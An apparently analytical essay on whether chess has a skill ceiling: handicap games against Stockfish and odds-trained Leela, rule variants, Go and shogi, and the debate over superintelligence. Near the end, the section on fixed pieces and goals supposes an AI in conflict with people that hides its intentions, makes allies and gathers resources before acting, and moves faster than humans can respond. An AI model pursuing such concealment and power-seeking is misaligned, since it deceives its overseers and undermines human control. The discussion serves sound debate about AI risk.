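In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal looked for the handicap that would let an amateur beat a top engine. The blogger, who estimated their own strength at about 1100 on FIDE's scale, played Stockfish 14 at the highest level on the website Lichess, where it searches for about a second per move. In an ordinary game, the Elo formula gives a player of this strength about one chance in 1.3 million.

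| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | One loss, nearly all the rest wins |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins, two losses |
| Rook | About 50 | One win, one draw, the rest losses |
| Knight | A few | All losses |

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the count is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine has few pieces left for an attack.

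By the same count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet titotal lost almost every game at rook odds. The extra rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so Stockfish had about as many active pieces as titotal in the opening. Larry Kaufman's estimates from many handicap games, in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), fit this explanation. He estimates that if the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1, a knight is worth about 3 at the start of the game, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Two bishops are then worth about 7, much closer to a queen than to a rook.

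Several readers objected that the experiment underestimates what a strong player can do when giving odds. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so in a lost position it picks the move that holds out best against accurate play, even if another move would be much harder for a human to answer. One reader had noticed that Stockfish often runs its king away to delay mate, which makes the win easier because the king no longer helps the defence. Stockfish's developers also tune it on games with equal material.

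Human players know how to do better. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. Online ratings are not equivalent to FIDE ratings and the games were fast, but most of his opponents must have been much better than titotal.

A value-preserving player would be even worse at giving odds than Stockfish. In a lost position every legal move preserves the result, so it would pick one at random. If titotal had an extra queen, he would beat it easily, even though it would never make a theoretical mistake.

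### Training an engine to give odds

On Lichess, Kaufman and volunteers run versions of Leela Chess Zero that specialise in handicap games. By December 2025 these versions had played more than a million games. At first they relied on Leela's contempt setting, which adjusts the search for a weaker opponent. Sadler (2024) explains in *GM David Navara* that this feature led to a knight-odds match with the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024.

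The volunteers then began to train separate networks for handicap games. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they start with a strong Leela network and have it play 100,000 to 500,000 games with a piece missing against networks that imitate human moves. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of these games, adds in the same thread that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns how to play with less material as one colour and how humans play as the other.

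This created a new problem, because the longer Leela analysed a trap, the more likely it was to find the refutation and reject it, even if a human would probably have fallen for the trap. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* understood that Leela had played worse at odds once it searched more than about 1,000 positions per move. In February 2025 the volunteers added "search contempt", which freezes the network's predictions of the opponent's replies so that the search keeps allowing for human errors. A later version uses an ordinary search for part of its analysis, to avoid blunders of its own.

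Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to rock-paper-scissors. Always playing paper works well against an opponent who favours rock but loses every round to one who notices the pattern.

The best trap in chess is often a move that loses faster against perfect play. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) discusses a choice between giving up a rook and allowing a checkmate that requires a sacrifice. Giving up the rook is almost the same as resigning, but even a grandmaster may miss the mate.

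These small differences add up over a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human makes a mistake 5% of the time against Stockfish's best defensive move and 20% of the time against a trickier but objectively worse one. If the engine gets five such choices in a game, the chance of at least one human mistake is 23% if it always plays the best move and 67% if it always plays the trickier one. An engine that plays the trickier moves would be better at odds, but from the normal starting position it would probably lose to one that plays the best moves, because a top engine would answer the tricks correctly.

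The odds versions use sound strategy as well as tricks. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one participant suggested that avoiding exchanges works well against humans but probably not against other engines. Kaufman disagreed because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4 against any opponent. In the group's tests, the odds versions did far better than ordinary engines against programs trained on human games. Kaufman expects their advantage to be smaller against traditional engines.

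### Results against titled players

In the table, "3+2" means three minutes per player for the game plus two seconds per move. Leela usually took only one or two seconds per move, even in the slow games.

| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Players above 3000 on Lichess' bullet scale | Queen | 1+0 | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
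| Jan 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Jan 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Feb to Dec 2025 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Nov 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
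| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | Lost 20–14 | 41% |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) is the source of the first result, which shows how much the special training helped. The engine Komodo Dragon had played three matches against grandmasters with the same handicap and time limit, and scored 33%, winning three games, drawing eight and losing ten. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the opponents were different, but the gap between them corresponds to about 400 rating points, far more than the difference between leading engines in ordinary chess.

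The human's thinking time matters a great deal. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Caruana, then second in the world, scored half a point in nine blitz games against Leela at knight odds, while the much lower-rated Benjamin won a slow match at the same handicap in the same month. Benjamin won the first two games. After the third, Kaufman let Leela search 50% more positions per move, and it won one of the last five games and drew the rest. Kaufman allowed that the improvement could be a coincidence. Leela scored 50% without its kingside knight and did worse without its queenside one.

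Nakamura's result at knight odds was good for a human. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players in the world top 50 had scored only 4%, with no wins, in 80 earlier games against the same version. Kaufman thought rook odds would be about right for Nakamura in blitz, but Nakamura lost a match at those odds by 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had White in eight of the 14 games. Leela was running on faster hardware by then, but Kaufman thought this had helped only modestly.

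Critics often object that blitz results prove little. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued that anyone can blunder at such speeds and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a 2200 player at 30+10. He estimated that the odds versions' performance ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

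The event in Jerusalem tested them in slow games. The players sat together in a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Those who received rook odds had an average rating of 2166, and Leela's score against them corresponds to a rating of 2321. In blitz at the same handicap, Leela had performed at 2909 against top grandmasters. The difference of almost 600 points is mostly due to the extra time the humans had. However, many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their strength.

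If a missing rook loses by force, Leela's opponents made a mistake that changed the theoretical result in at least 26 of the 31 games. Kaufman found that the humans won only when Lichess gave their moves an accuracy of at least 97%, and that they lost some games with 90% to 92%. A player who gives away a winning advantage gets a lower accuracy score, so the high scores in won games are partly a consequence of winning and don't mean that rook odds are nearly fair against good play.

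The largest handicap in the table apart from a full queen is queen for knight, where Leela starts without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. At 3+0 and similar time limits, Leela scored more than 86% in its first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won by 20 to 14. The next-best player scored 25–32, and hardly anyone else reached 30%.

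Beating Leela at this handicap took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped considerably. Leela often closed the position, which forced the human to give back material to make progress. Drawing was fairly easy because Leela usually accepted a repetition when far behind, but a player needed wins to take the prize.

Without its queen, Leela can beat the best players only in very fast games. Nakamura drew a match against it at one minute per game. According to Kaufman, the best players win if they get two minutes per game, or one minute plus an extra second per move. But players below the level of FIDE master, the title below international master, generally can't win a blitz match even with an extra queen. titotal, who probably had more time to think in the games against Stockfish, would therefore have little chance against this version of Leela in blitz.

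Public game records may make Leela look somewhat stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* presents results for 14 larger handicaps, and the person who collected the data won more often than expected from the statistics for their rating. One user also played more than a thousand of the games. Matches against named grandmasters avoid these problems, but the samples are small.

### What a handicap measures

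Kaufman used the Jerusalem results and earlier games to estimate the rating a player would need to score 50% against Leela in classical chess. The estimates are about 2000 if Leela starts without two knights, 2400 without a rook and 2600 without one knight.

These handicaps are hard to convert into an ordinary rating for Leela because a knight's value in rating points depends on how strong the players are. titotal quotes an earlier estimate by Kaufman that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master. Adding 1,000 to 2600 gives 3600, close to the engines' ratings on some lists. But Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even at knight odds with students rated around 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 points. Between players at 1400 and 1100 it is worth 300, and between average eight-year-olds perhaps 50, because they lose pieces so often anyway.

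The value also depends on the engine's skill at giving odds. In November 2023, Kaufman wrote in *LeelaKnightOdds* (Kaufman, 2023) that he would still bet on Nakamura at knight odds with 5+2. Eighteen months later, Nakamura scored 12.5% at 3+2. If the two had been level in 2023, this would mean the engine had gained about 340 points, although the shorter time limit accounts for some of that. By comparison, Stockfish gained only about 25 points a year in ordinary chess on the Computer Chess Index.

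So engines can get much better at playing with odds while their ratings in ordinary chess hardly change. When an engine usually draws from the normal starting position, those draws limit how many points a better player can take from it, but not how much material that player could give a human and still win.

Handicap games have a different limit, because a player with an extra rook who never gives up a forced win beats any opponent, however intelligent. With a large enough handicap, even a beginner can do this. The results show that the handicap needed is far more than a knight for grandmasters in blitz, and probably not much more than a knight in classical games for now. Blass (2025) reports that Leela's volunteers expect it to beat top humans at rook odds in classical games eventually, but not yet.

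Leela could improve by searching for longer than a second or two, or by using a particular opponent's earlier games, whereas it now relies on a model of human players in general. It also had no network trained for queen-for-knight odds and used one trained for rook odds instead.

### Different starting positions and rules

Removing a piece is one way to change how easily the weaker side can draw. Engine tournaments use biased openings for the same purpose. Other proposals change the rules or both players' starting position.

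Fischer random chess, also called Chess960 or Freestyle chess, has 960 possible starting positions, which makes prepared openings almost useless. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) cites an analysis of all 960 that gives White an average advantage of 0.33 pawns. Modern engines score the ordinary starting position between 0.22 and 0.25, so it is slightly more balanced than average. These figures are well below the advantage of about one pawn at which engines can't easily tell a draw from a win. Most of the 960 positions are therefore probably draws with perfect play too, and engines should draw many games from them.

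Humans have to find their own moves from the start, so they should make more mistakes. In the final of the first official Freestyle world championship in February 2026, Carlsen won the third game against Caruana from a completely lost position and took the match 2.5–1.5 (Behrend 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*). If the starting position was a draw, both players made serious errors in that game. But four games are too few to estimate the draw rate reliably.

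In their 2020 study, DeepMind and Kramnik tested nine changes to the rules of chess, including a ban on castling. Castling moves the king to safety early, so without it the king is exposed for longer and more games should end in an attack. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch, which showed how strong players might play it after years of experience. Under the ordinary rules, with a minute per move, AlphaZero drew 98% of its games against itself. A rule change like the castling ban can raise or lower that rate without making the program stronger or weaker.

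Qi's own proposal, from April 2026, changes only the rule that a game is drawn when the same position occurs three times. White would lose if responsible for the third repetition, while Black could still draw this way. The change is meant to reduce both the number of draws and White's first-move advantage. Penalising both colours would increase that advantage, because Black needs repetitions more often as a defence. Chinese chess already restricts repetition by both sides, and a player who keeps checking or chasing a piece has to stop or lose.

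To test the rule, Qi had Stockfish play itself from 100 openings, with equal or unequal search depths and different attitudes to draws. One set of games used the ordinary rules, and Qi rescored them as if the new rule had applied. In the other set, White was not allowed to complete a repetition. The draw rate fell in both equal-strength settings, and Black's wins increased more than White's. White won some additional games under the rule even when it searched two plies less than Black, because it had to play on where it would otherwise have repeated moves.

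Qi also trained a new engine on more than two million games under the changed rule. It evaluated White's initial advantage at about 0.01 pawns, compared with Stockfish's 0.22. This comparison is unreliable because the new engine is much weaker and may evaluate the starting position differently regardless of the rule. In another test, Qi took about 10,000 positions where a network trained under the old rules favored repeating moves, and compared its evaluations with those of a network trained under the new rules. The new rule should matter most in these positions, but White's average score fell by only 0.012 pawns. The rule therefore seems unlikely to reduce White's initial advantage by 0.21 pawns.

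The Stockfish games also have a weakness. Qi removed White's repeating move only when White was about to play it, so the engine's search still treated future repetitions as draws. White could therefore reach positions where every alternative to repeating was bad. Qi considers this effect minor, but an engine whose search included the rule would avoid some of the resulting losses as White and try to cause them as Black.

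Eliminating drawn results does not by itself remove the rating ceiling. In an Armageddon game, which organisers use to break ties, a draw counts as a win for Black. Suppose a weaker player never beats a perfect opponent but holds the position to a draw in half the games with each colour. Under ordinary scoring, this player gets 25%. Under Armageddon scoring, the player wins half the games with Black and none with White, which is also 25%. The perfect player's lead is 191 rating points in both cases, even though the Armageddon match has no drawn results. To raise the ceiling, a rule has to make it harder for the weaker player to hold the position.

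### Shogi and Go

Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess, have very few draws. A shogi player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so exchanges don't lead to the bare endgames that are often drawn in chess. In Go, the player with more territory wins, so a small advantage that would not win a chess game is enough. The second player also gets a fixed number of extra points, normally including a half point that rules out ties.

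Regan compared the three games in 2017, shortly after DeepMind's programs mastered them. The table shows the figures from *Truth From Zero?*.

| Game | Program | Program's rating | Lead over the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero | Below 3500 | Less than 700 |
| Shogi | AlphaZero | About 4500 | More than 1,500 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | More than 1,500 |

A 700-point lead means the human would need one draw in about 29 games. At 1,500 points, the human would need one win in about 5,600. Regan attributed the difference between chess and Go to the large number of draws in chess. This makes sense because a chess player can make several small concessions and still draw, whereas in Go each lost point brings the player closer to losing.

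The exact numbers are less reliable, because the shogi and chess leads both come from subtracting ratings taken from separate pools. A lead in Go also doesn't measure the same thing as an equal lead in chess. If one game gives the better player more chances to use a small advantage, equal improvements in play will produce larger rating gaps in that game.

The chess figure is also out of date. The Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 at 3665, which is 861 points above Carlsen's 2804. This comparison mixes rating pools too, but engines have clearly moved further ahead.

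Go has a handicap system that avoids some of these problems. The weaker player places several stones on the board before the game starts, and each additional stone gives a fairly small advantage, much smaller than that of an extra chess piece. One player estimates that the program KataGo, running on a home computer, can give the world's best players a handicap of three or four stones and have an even game.

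In some of KataGo's training games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides had this information. The stronger side therefore learned to prefer positions where a weaker opponent was likely to make mistakes. This training was much less specialised than that of Leela's odds versions, so a Go program trained specifically against human-like opponents might be able to give more handicap stones than KataGo can.

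Before such programs existed, professionals often guessed that they would need about three or four stones against a perfect player. They probably underestimated how much stronger a perfect player would be. Their guess would mean that KataGo is already close to perfect, but in the Go test described earlier, it lost some winning late positions, which are far simpler than a whole game. However, KataGo normally searches much more than it did in that test.

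## What a ceiling in chess implies about the value of greater intelligence

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see the ceiling in chess as a reason to expect little from superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. The ceiling could mean three different things:

- There is a best possible level of play.
- Extra skill gains little against opponents who are already close to that level.
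- Extra skill gains little against much weaker opponents.

All three are true of noughts and crosses. Perfect play leads to a draw, and a child who has learned it never loses, even to a superintelligence.

Chess also has a best possible level of play, because every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. From the normal starting position, the strongest players gain little from extra skill against one another. AlphaZero drew nearly all its slower games against itself, and players in recent correspondence finals drew about as often. Newer engines still beat older ones, though mostly from openings that testers choose to make draws less likely.

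Skill far above the human level is worth a great deal against much weaker opponents. Stockfish's 808-point lead over Carlsen, taken at face value, implies that he would score about one point in every 106 games against it. If perfect play were 191 points above Stockfish, he would score about one point in every 315 games against a perfect player. The perfect player would hardly improve on Stockfish's score, only because Stockfish already wins nearly every game. Handicap games leave more room for improvement, and Leela's results at knight odds have improved much faster than engine ratings in ordinary chess.

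Friedel bases his ceiling of about 4000 on draws between players of similar strength, which does not show how badly either would beat Carlsen. A reader added that the argument covers only the traditional starting position, since White might have a forced win in some of the 960 starting positions of Fischer random chess.

### Felten's argument about self-improving machines

The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question this argument in a blog post for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. The ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency had grown exponentially. Each doubling of these inputs had therefore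 added only about the same number of rating points.

Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like this. If I is a machine's intelligence and t is time, the machine improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = k × log I,

where k is a constant. The logarithm of 10,000 is twice the logarithm of 100, so a machine that is a hundred times as intelligent improves only twice as fast. After a long time T, log I is close to log T, and adding up the gains gives an intelligence of roughly k × T × log T. This is barely faster than growth in a straight line.

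The table compares this equation with other assumptions. In each case, the machine starts at 100 on some scale of intelligence and initially gains 4.6 units a year.

| Yearly gain in intelligence | Years to get from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2,150 |
| Proportional to log I (Felten) | 1,216 |
| Proportional to I | 100 |
| Proportional to I × log I | 69 |

In the last row, Felten's diminishing returns still apply, but the number of machines doing the research grows in proportion to their intelligence, perhaps because better machines earn more money for computers. This turns very slow growth into faster-than-exponential growth. The last row is probably too optimistic, because many machines working at once would duplicate some work, but it shows how much the result depends on factors that Felten's equation leaves out.

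*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar objection to the writer Ramez Naam's argument that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could only design one 70% as intelligent as itself. It replies that the AI could copy itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation when a capable AI could acquire more. Michael Morehouse, a reader of Felten's series, also asked why an unlimited supply of excellent machines wouldn't count as an explosion. Felten answered that endless chess engines would change very little, so nobody is making them. He is right about chess engines, but extra AI researchers would be much more useful.

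Other readers objected to the choice of scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Felten, Princeton CITP, 2018) describes an alternative called ExpElo, which predicts the same results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Engines have historically gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth in ExpElo, at 33% a year.

Felten considered Elo the more natural measure of skill, partly because the US Chess Federation divides its players into classes 200 Elo points wide. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that games only show which player is better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess but thought that other tasks had a natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. Even there, the same progress can look small or large, because a program that improves from 98% to 99% correct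 gains one percentage point but halves its mistakes.

Chess ratings, on any scale, don't measure how much faster a better machine does AI research, so they can't settle how quickly machines would improve themselves. Felten wrote that we can't know whether designing machines is like chess, but he found it very plausible and left the burden of proof with those who predict an intelligence explosion. His argument does show that self-improvement need not lead to one.

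Felten argues from diminishing returns, which don't require a ceiling. The straight line on his graph began when programs were still weaker than the best humans. He also expected a ceiling soon, because Regan had estimated perfect play at 3600 and AlphaZero was rated about 3500. At 50 points a year, that left only a couple of years of growth. Almost nine years later, engines are still improving, although Stockfish has recently gained about half that much per year.

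### How far people are below the ceiling

In AI debates, "foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence. *Why I'm sceptical of foom* argues that extra thinking brings diminishing returns, and that the best humans may be closer to a superintelligence than to the average person. One of its examples is that Carlsen's rating is closer to Stockfish's than to the median human's.

The example holds if we compare the ratings directly. Carlsen is 808 points below Stockfish and 876 points above the median player in Ben-Moshe and Genesove's post-pandemic sample, which already excludes beginners. But he would lose almost every game to Stockfish, so the comparison mainly shows how widely human skill varies.

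A commenter on the post replied that chess and Go are bounded domains. The commenter would not be surprised if Carlsen were closer to an unbounded superintelligence than to a median player. The commenter also objected to the post's example of inventing general relativity. Neither a rock nor an average person could have invented it, but the person would do better than the rock on a test of scientific ability. Pass-or-fail measures hide such differences, just as a long run of draws can hide a difference between two engines.

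GoteNoSente, a forum member who plays at about 2200 on Lichess, describes the levels above a good amateur. A grandmaster would beat GoteNoSente 90–95% of the time but lose a ten-game match to a world-class player by about 8.5 to 1.5. A world champion would lose almost every game to Stockfish on a smartphone, which would lose most of its games to Stockfish on a powerful desktop computer. At the top, GoteNoSente imagines an opponent with unlimited retries, who could find and exploit every weakness of the desktop version.

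The rating gap between the phone and the desktop is probably overstated. Stockfish 14 gained only about 65 rating points from eight times as much thinking time when games started from balanced openings, so the phone should draw most of its games against the desktop from those openings. The phone's engine is already so far ahead of the world champion that uncertainty about the rating gaps above it makes little difference to people.

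Another argument from chess is that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can understand most of its moves. It found no way to force a win from the starting position. By analogy, a superintelligence designing a factory or a fusion reactor might use familiar methods more efficiently and still need experiments, energy and materials.

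A ceiling in chess is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything it liked, but it is weaker evidence that people could compete with one. AlphaZero and human grandmasters share many ideas about openings, but AlphaZero applies them more accurately on nearly every move, and the small differences add up to a win.

The same argument has led to a prediction about handicaps that wrongly treats a queen's value in rating points as fixed, when it depends on the players and the time limit. The prediction was that, if a pawn is worth 200 rating points, an engine rated 3500 should play at about 1500 without its queen and lose badly to a grandmaster. A grandmaster would win in slow games, but at one minute per player, Leela has played without its queen and still outscored some of the best players on Lichess.

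### Winning without perfect or general understanding

Even the strongest engines misjudge some positions that a beginner can understand. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a fortress, a position where the weaker side can shut out the attacker for good. White has extra rooks but cannot break through, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to a draw under the fifty-move rule. Leela does no better on such positions.

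Stockfish is therefore neither perfect nor better than people at every part of chess, but it would still be about a 100 to 1 favourite against Carlsen at his peak. The essay concludes that an AI might similarly win a struggle for control of the future without surpassing people at everything. Its example is an AI that beats people at everything except the abstract reasoning puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

One reader commented that this weakness has lasted because fortresses are so rare in the developers' test games that detecting them hasn't been worth the extra complexity. The reader thought the problem would be fairly easy to fix in a slightly weaker version of an engine. The author suspected a deeper flaw, because engines also fail on composed problems hundreds of moves long that people can solve by noticing that every move is forced.

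How much a weakness matters depends on whether an opponent can exploit it. GoteNoSente notes that positions the best chess engines misplay are easy to construct but very hard to exploit in a real game. In Go, researchers found weaknesses in superhuman programs that people could exploit in real games, though GoteNoSente believes developers have since largely fixed them. A narrow weakness can therefore undo a large advantage if the weaker side can find it and steer the game towards it. People facing an AI would have fewer chances to do this if they could not test the AI beforehand or if a single loss were irreversible.

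Even a modest advantage can become decisive over several games. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Carlsen at his peak. By the Elo formula, Komodo should score 94% of the points. If we treat this as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Draws would make an upset even less likely. If Komodo instead scored its 94% by winning 88% of the games and drawing the other 12%, it would never lose a match and would tie about one match in 40,000.

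The same essay also compares animals by neuron count, giving about 250,000 for a fly, 71 million for a house mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. A cat has almost eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as intelligent. Humans have 113 times as many as a cat, and have gone to the moon and driven many other species to extinction. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, and human power also depends on language and accumulated knowledge, but the comparison still shows that small returns per neuron can add up to large effects.

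### Fixed pieces, rules and goals

Leela can beat grandmasters in blitz when it starts without a knight, but no player can overcome a large enough handicap. Superior intelligence can therefore make up for some disadvantages in resources, but not all of them. This matters in conflicts between people and an AI, because people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations.

Chess fixes each side's resources before the first move. The weaker side can't add pieces, take over the opponent's or postpone the game until it is stronger. In a real conflict, an AI with few resources would have good reasons to cooperate, make allies or hide its intentions while it gathered more. If we model the conflict as starting with an open attack on a much stronger opponent, we assume that the AI has already chosen a poor strategy.

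Chess also makes the players take turns. An engine that finds a good move in a hundredth of a second still has to wait for its opponent. Outside chess, a faster AI could act many times before people responded, at least on computers, where actions take little time. Its speed would help less in building a factory, because it would still have to wait for concrete to set.

These freedoms also help the defenders. People can change the rules, disconnect a computer or restrict what an AI may use, even before a conflict begins. They can also get help from other AI systems, which chess players aren't allowed to do during a game. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* therefore compares an AI that makes long-term plans with people who have their own AI tools, rather than people on their own.

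The history of chess suggests that such help can make the human unnecessary. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which people play with the help of engines. According to the essay *AI is not normal technology*, the human stopped adding anything around 2013. Barak and Edelman believe that human–engine teams consistently beat engines in the 1990s and 2000s, but know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero. In correspondence chess, where people still choose the moves, nearly every game is a draw, so the results don't show how much the players contribute.

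Human control could still matter even if people added nothing to the quality of decisions. A person who follows every engine recommendation contributes no chess skill but still decides whether to play. It is less certain that people would keep this choice with an AI they can't reliably control. Chess engines provide no evidence about this, because they have no goals outside the game.

### Tasks where people may already be near the limit

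In a section on games in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess makes superintelligence look more plausible than it is. They say machines far surpass people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't require. They expect to find few real-world cognitive tasks where AI can surpass people by as much.

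Narayanan and Kapoor argue that on many tasks the remaining mistakes come from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They call this "irreducible error" and think that people are already close to the limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the same work, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits on knowledge, as in medical research.

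This argument needs evidence about where people stand on each task, because a ceiling can exist without people being near it. In chess, the best humans were hundreds of rating points below the best play then possible, and they could not have measured the gap before engines overtook them. GoteNoSente recalls that many strong players in the 1990s were convinced engines would never have the strategic judgement to beat a world champion.

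The gap between people and machines also varies between tasks. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, points out that even a simple computer is good at arithmetic, whereas Deep Blue used a supercomputer and beat Kasparov by only two wins to one, with three draws. People were much closer to machines at chess than at arithmetic, yet only about 15 years later they were useless as an engine's partner.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives two examples where speed was not the main obstacle. The first is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% until AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, reached about 90%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the task has a ceiling, but people were far below it. The second is proving theorems, where AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for years.

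The reply also says that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing, but its evidence is not that strong. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. If the trend continues, models would match those forecasters by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so models would have to improve well beyond that level to refute them.

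On persuasion, the reply cites a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. This suggests that people are not at the limit of persuasiveness in debates. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act in ways that require a sacrifice, and changing one's mind in a debate requires very little.

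Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it. The reply objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Comparing the results of people using AI with those of the AI alone avoids this problem. If the people using AI do no better, they have added nothing to its performance.

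Their broader position does not depend on where the human limit lies. In a later guide on the website AI as Normal Technology, they stress that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so institutions have many opportunities to influence the outcome. This could be true even if AI became as dominant in most tasks as it is in chess.

Barak and Edelman argue that unpredictability limits the value of greater intelligence. They accept that AI will process information much better than people do, and expect this to help most with work that someone can evaluate soon after it is finished, such as a computer program or a bridge design. They expect it to help less with running a company or a country because, over many years, small unforeseen events change the results of a plan. Similarly, a better weather forecaster has a large advantage in predicting the next few days but almost none in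 predicting a particular day next year.

They support this with Swedish army test scores. Doctors averaged 7.4 on the test, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. If the ability the test measures were the key to running a company, we would expect companies to hire heads with higher scores.

The same data also partly support the opposite view. The average rises from 5.8 for the heads of the smallest companies in the table to 6.7 for those of the largest, so the ability may be worth more in bigger jobs. Averages also can't show how well someone far outside the human range would do. Most importantly, a long-term planner doesn't have to predict everything. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. For example,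 a company that can't predict what a rival will do may be able to buy the rival.

### Which features of chess cause the ceiling

A commenter on Felten's post, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, warned against treating success in board games as a guide to work such as investing or management. In chess and Go, players see the whole position, chance plays no part, the possible moves are limited and everyone agrees on who has won. The table lists four features of chess that might limit the value of extra skill, with examples of tasks that do and don't share them.

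| Feature of chess | Possible effect on a stronger player | Task that shares it | Task that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker side can force a draw | Can't win against sound defence | Reading a message in an unbreakable cipher | Racing a rival to a discovery |
| Both sides see everything | Can't profit from secrets | Checking a published proof | Negotiating a price |
| Every game starts afresh and nearly level | Can't build on earlier wins | Sitting a standard exam | Investing |
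| The rules and goal are fixed | Can't look for an easier contest | Solving a set puzzle | Politics |

The forced draw has the greatest effect on chess ratings. Like chess, Go gives both players full information, a fixed start and fixed rules, but it has almost no draws. GoteNoSente says a game of Go lasts about 250 moves, so even a slightly stronger player can win reliably. GoteNoSente also expects the ceiling on skill to be higher in Go than in most real problems, which is a reason to be cautious about using Go as evidence for the power of superintelligence.

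Hidden information can make intelligence more or less valuable. A better negotiator can infer what the other side will accept, an advantage that doesn't exist when everything is visible. But if the missing information can't be inferred, as with next year's weather, the better thinker can only guess like everyone else. So full information isn't in itself a reason to expect a low ceiling.

Stockfish starts every game with the same 16 pieces, even after a win, so small advantages don't grow from one game to the next. They can grow for an investor who reinvests the profits. At a return of 7% a year, money grows to about 29 times its original value in 50 years, while at 8% it grows to about 47 times, which is 59% more. This growth also has limits, since unusually high returns are harder to earn with a large fund, but those limits are different from the ones in chess.

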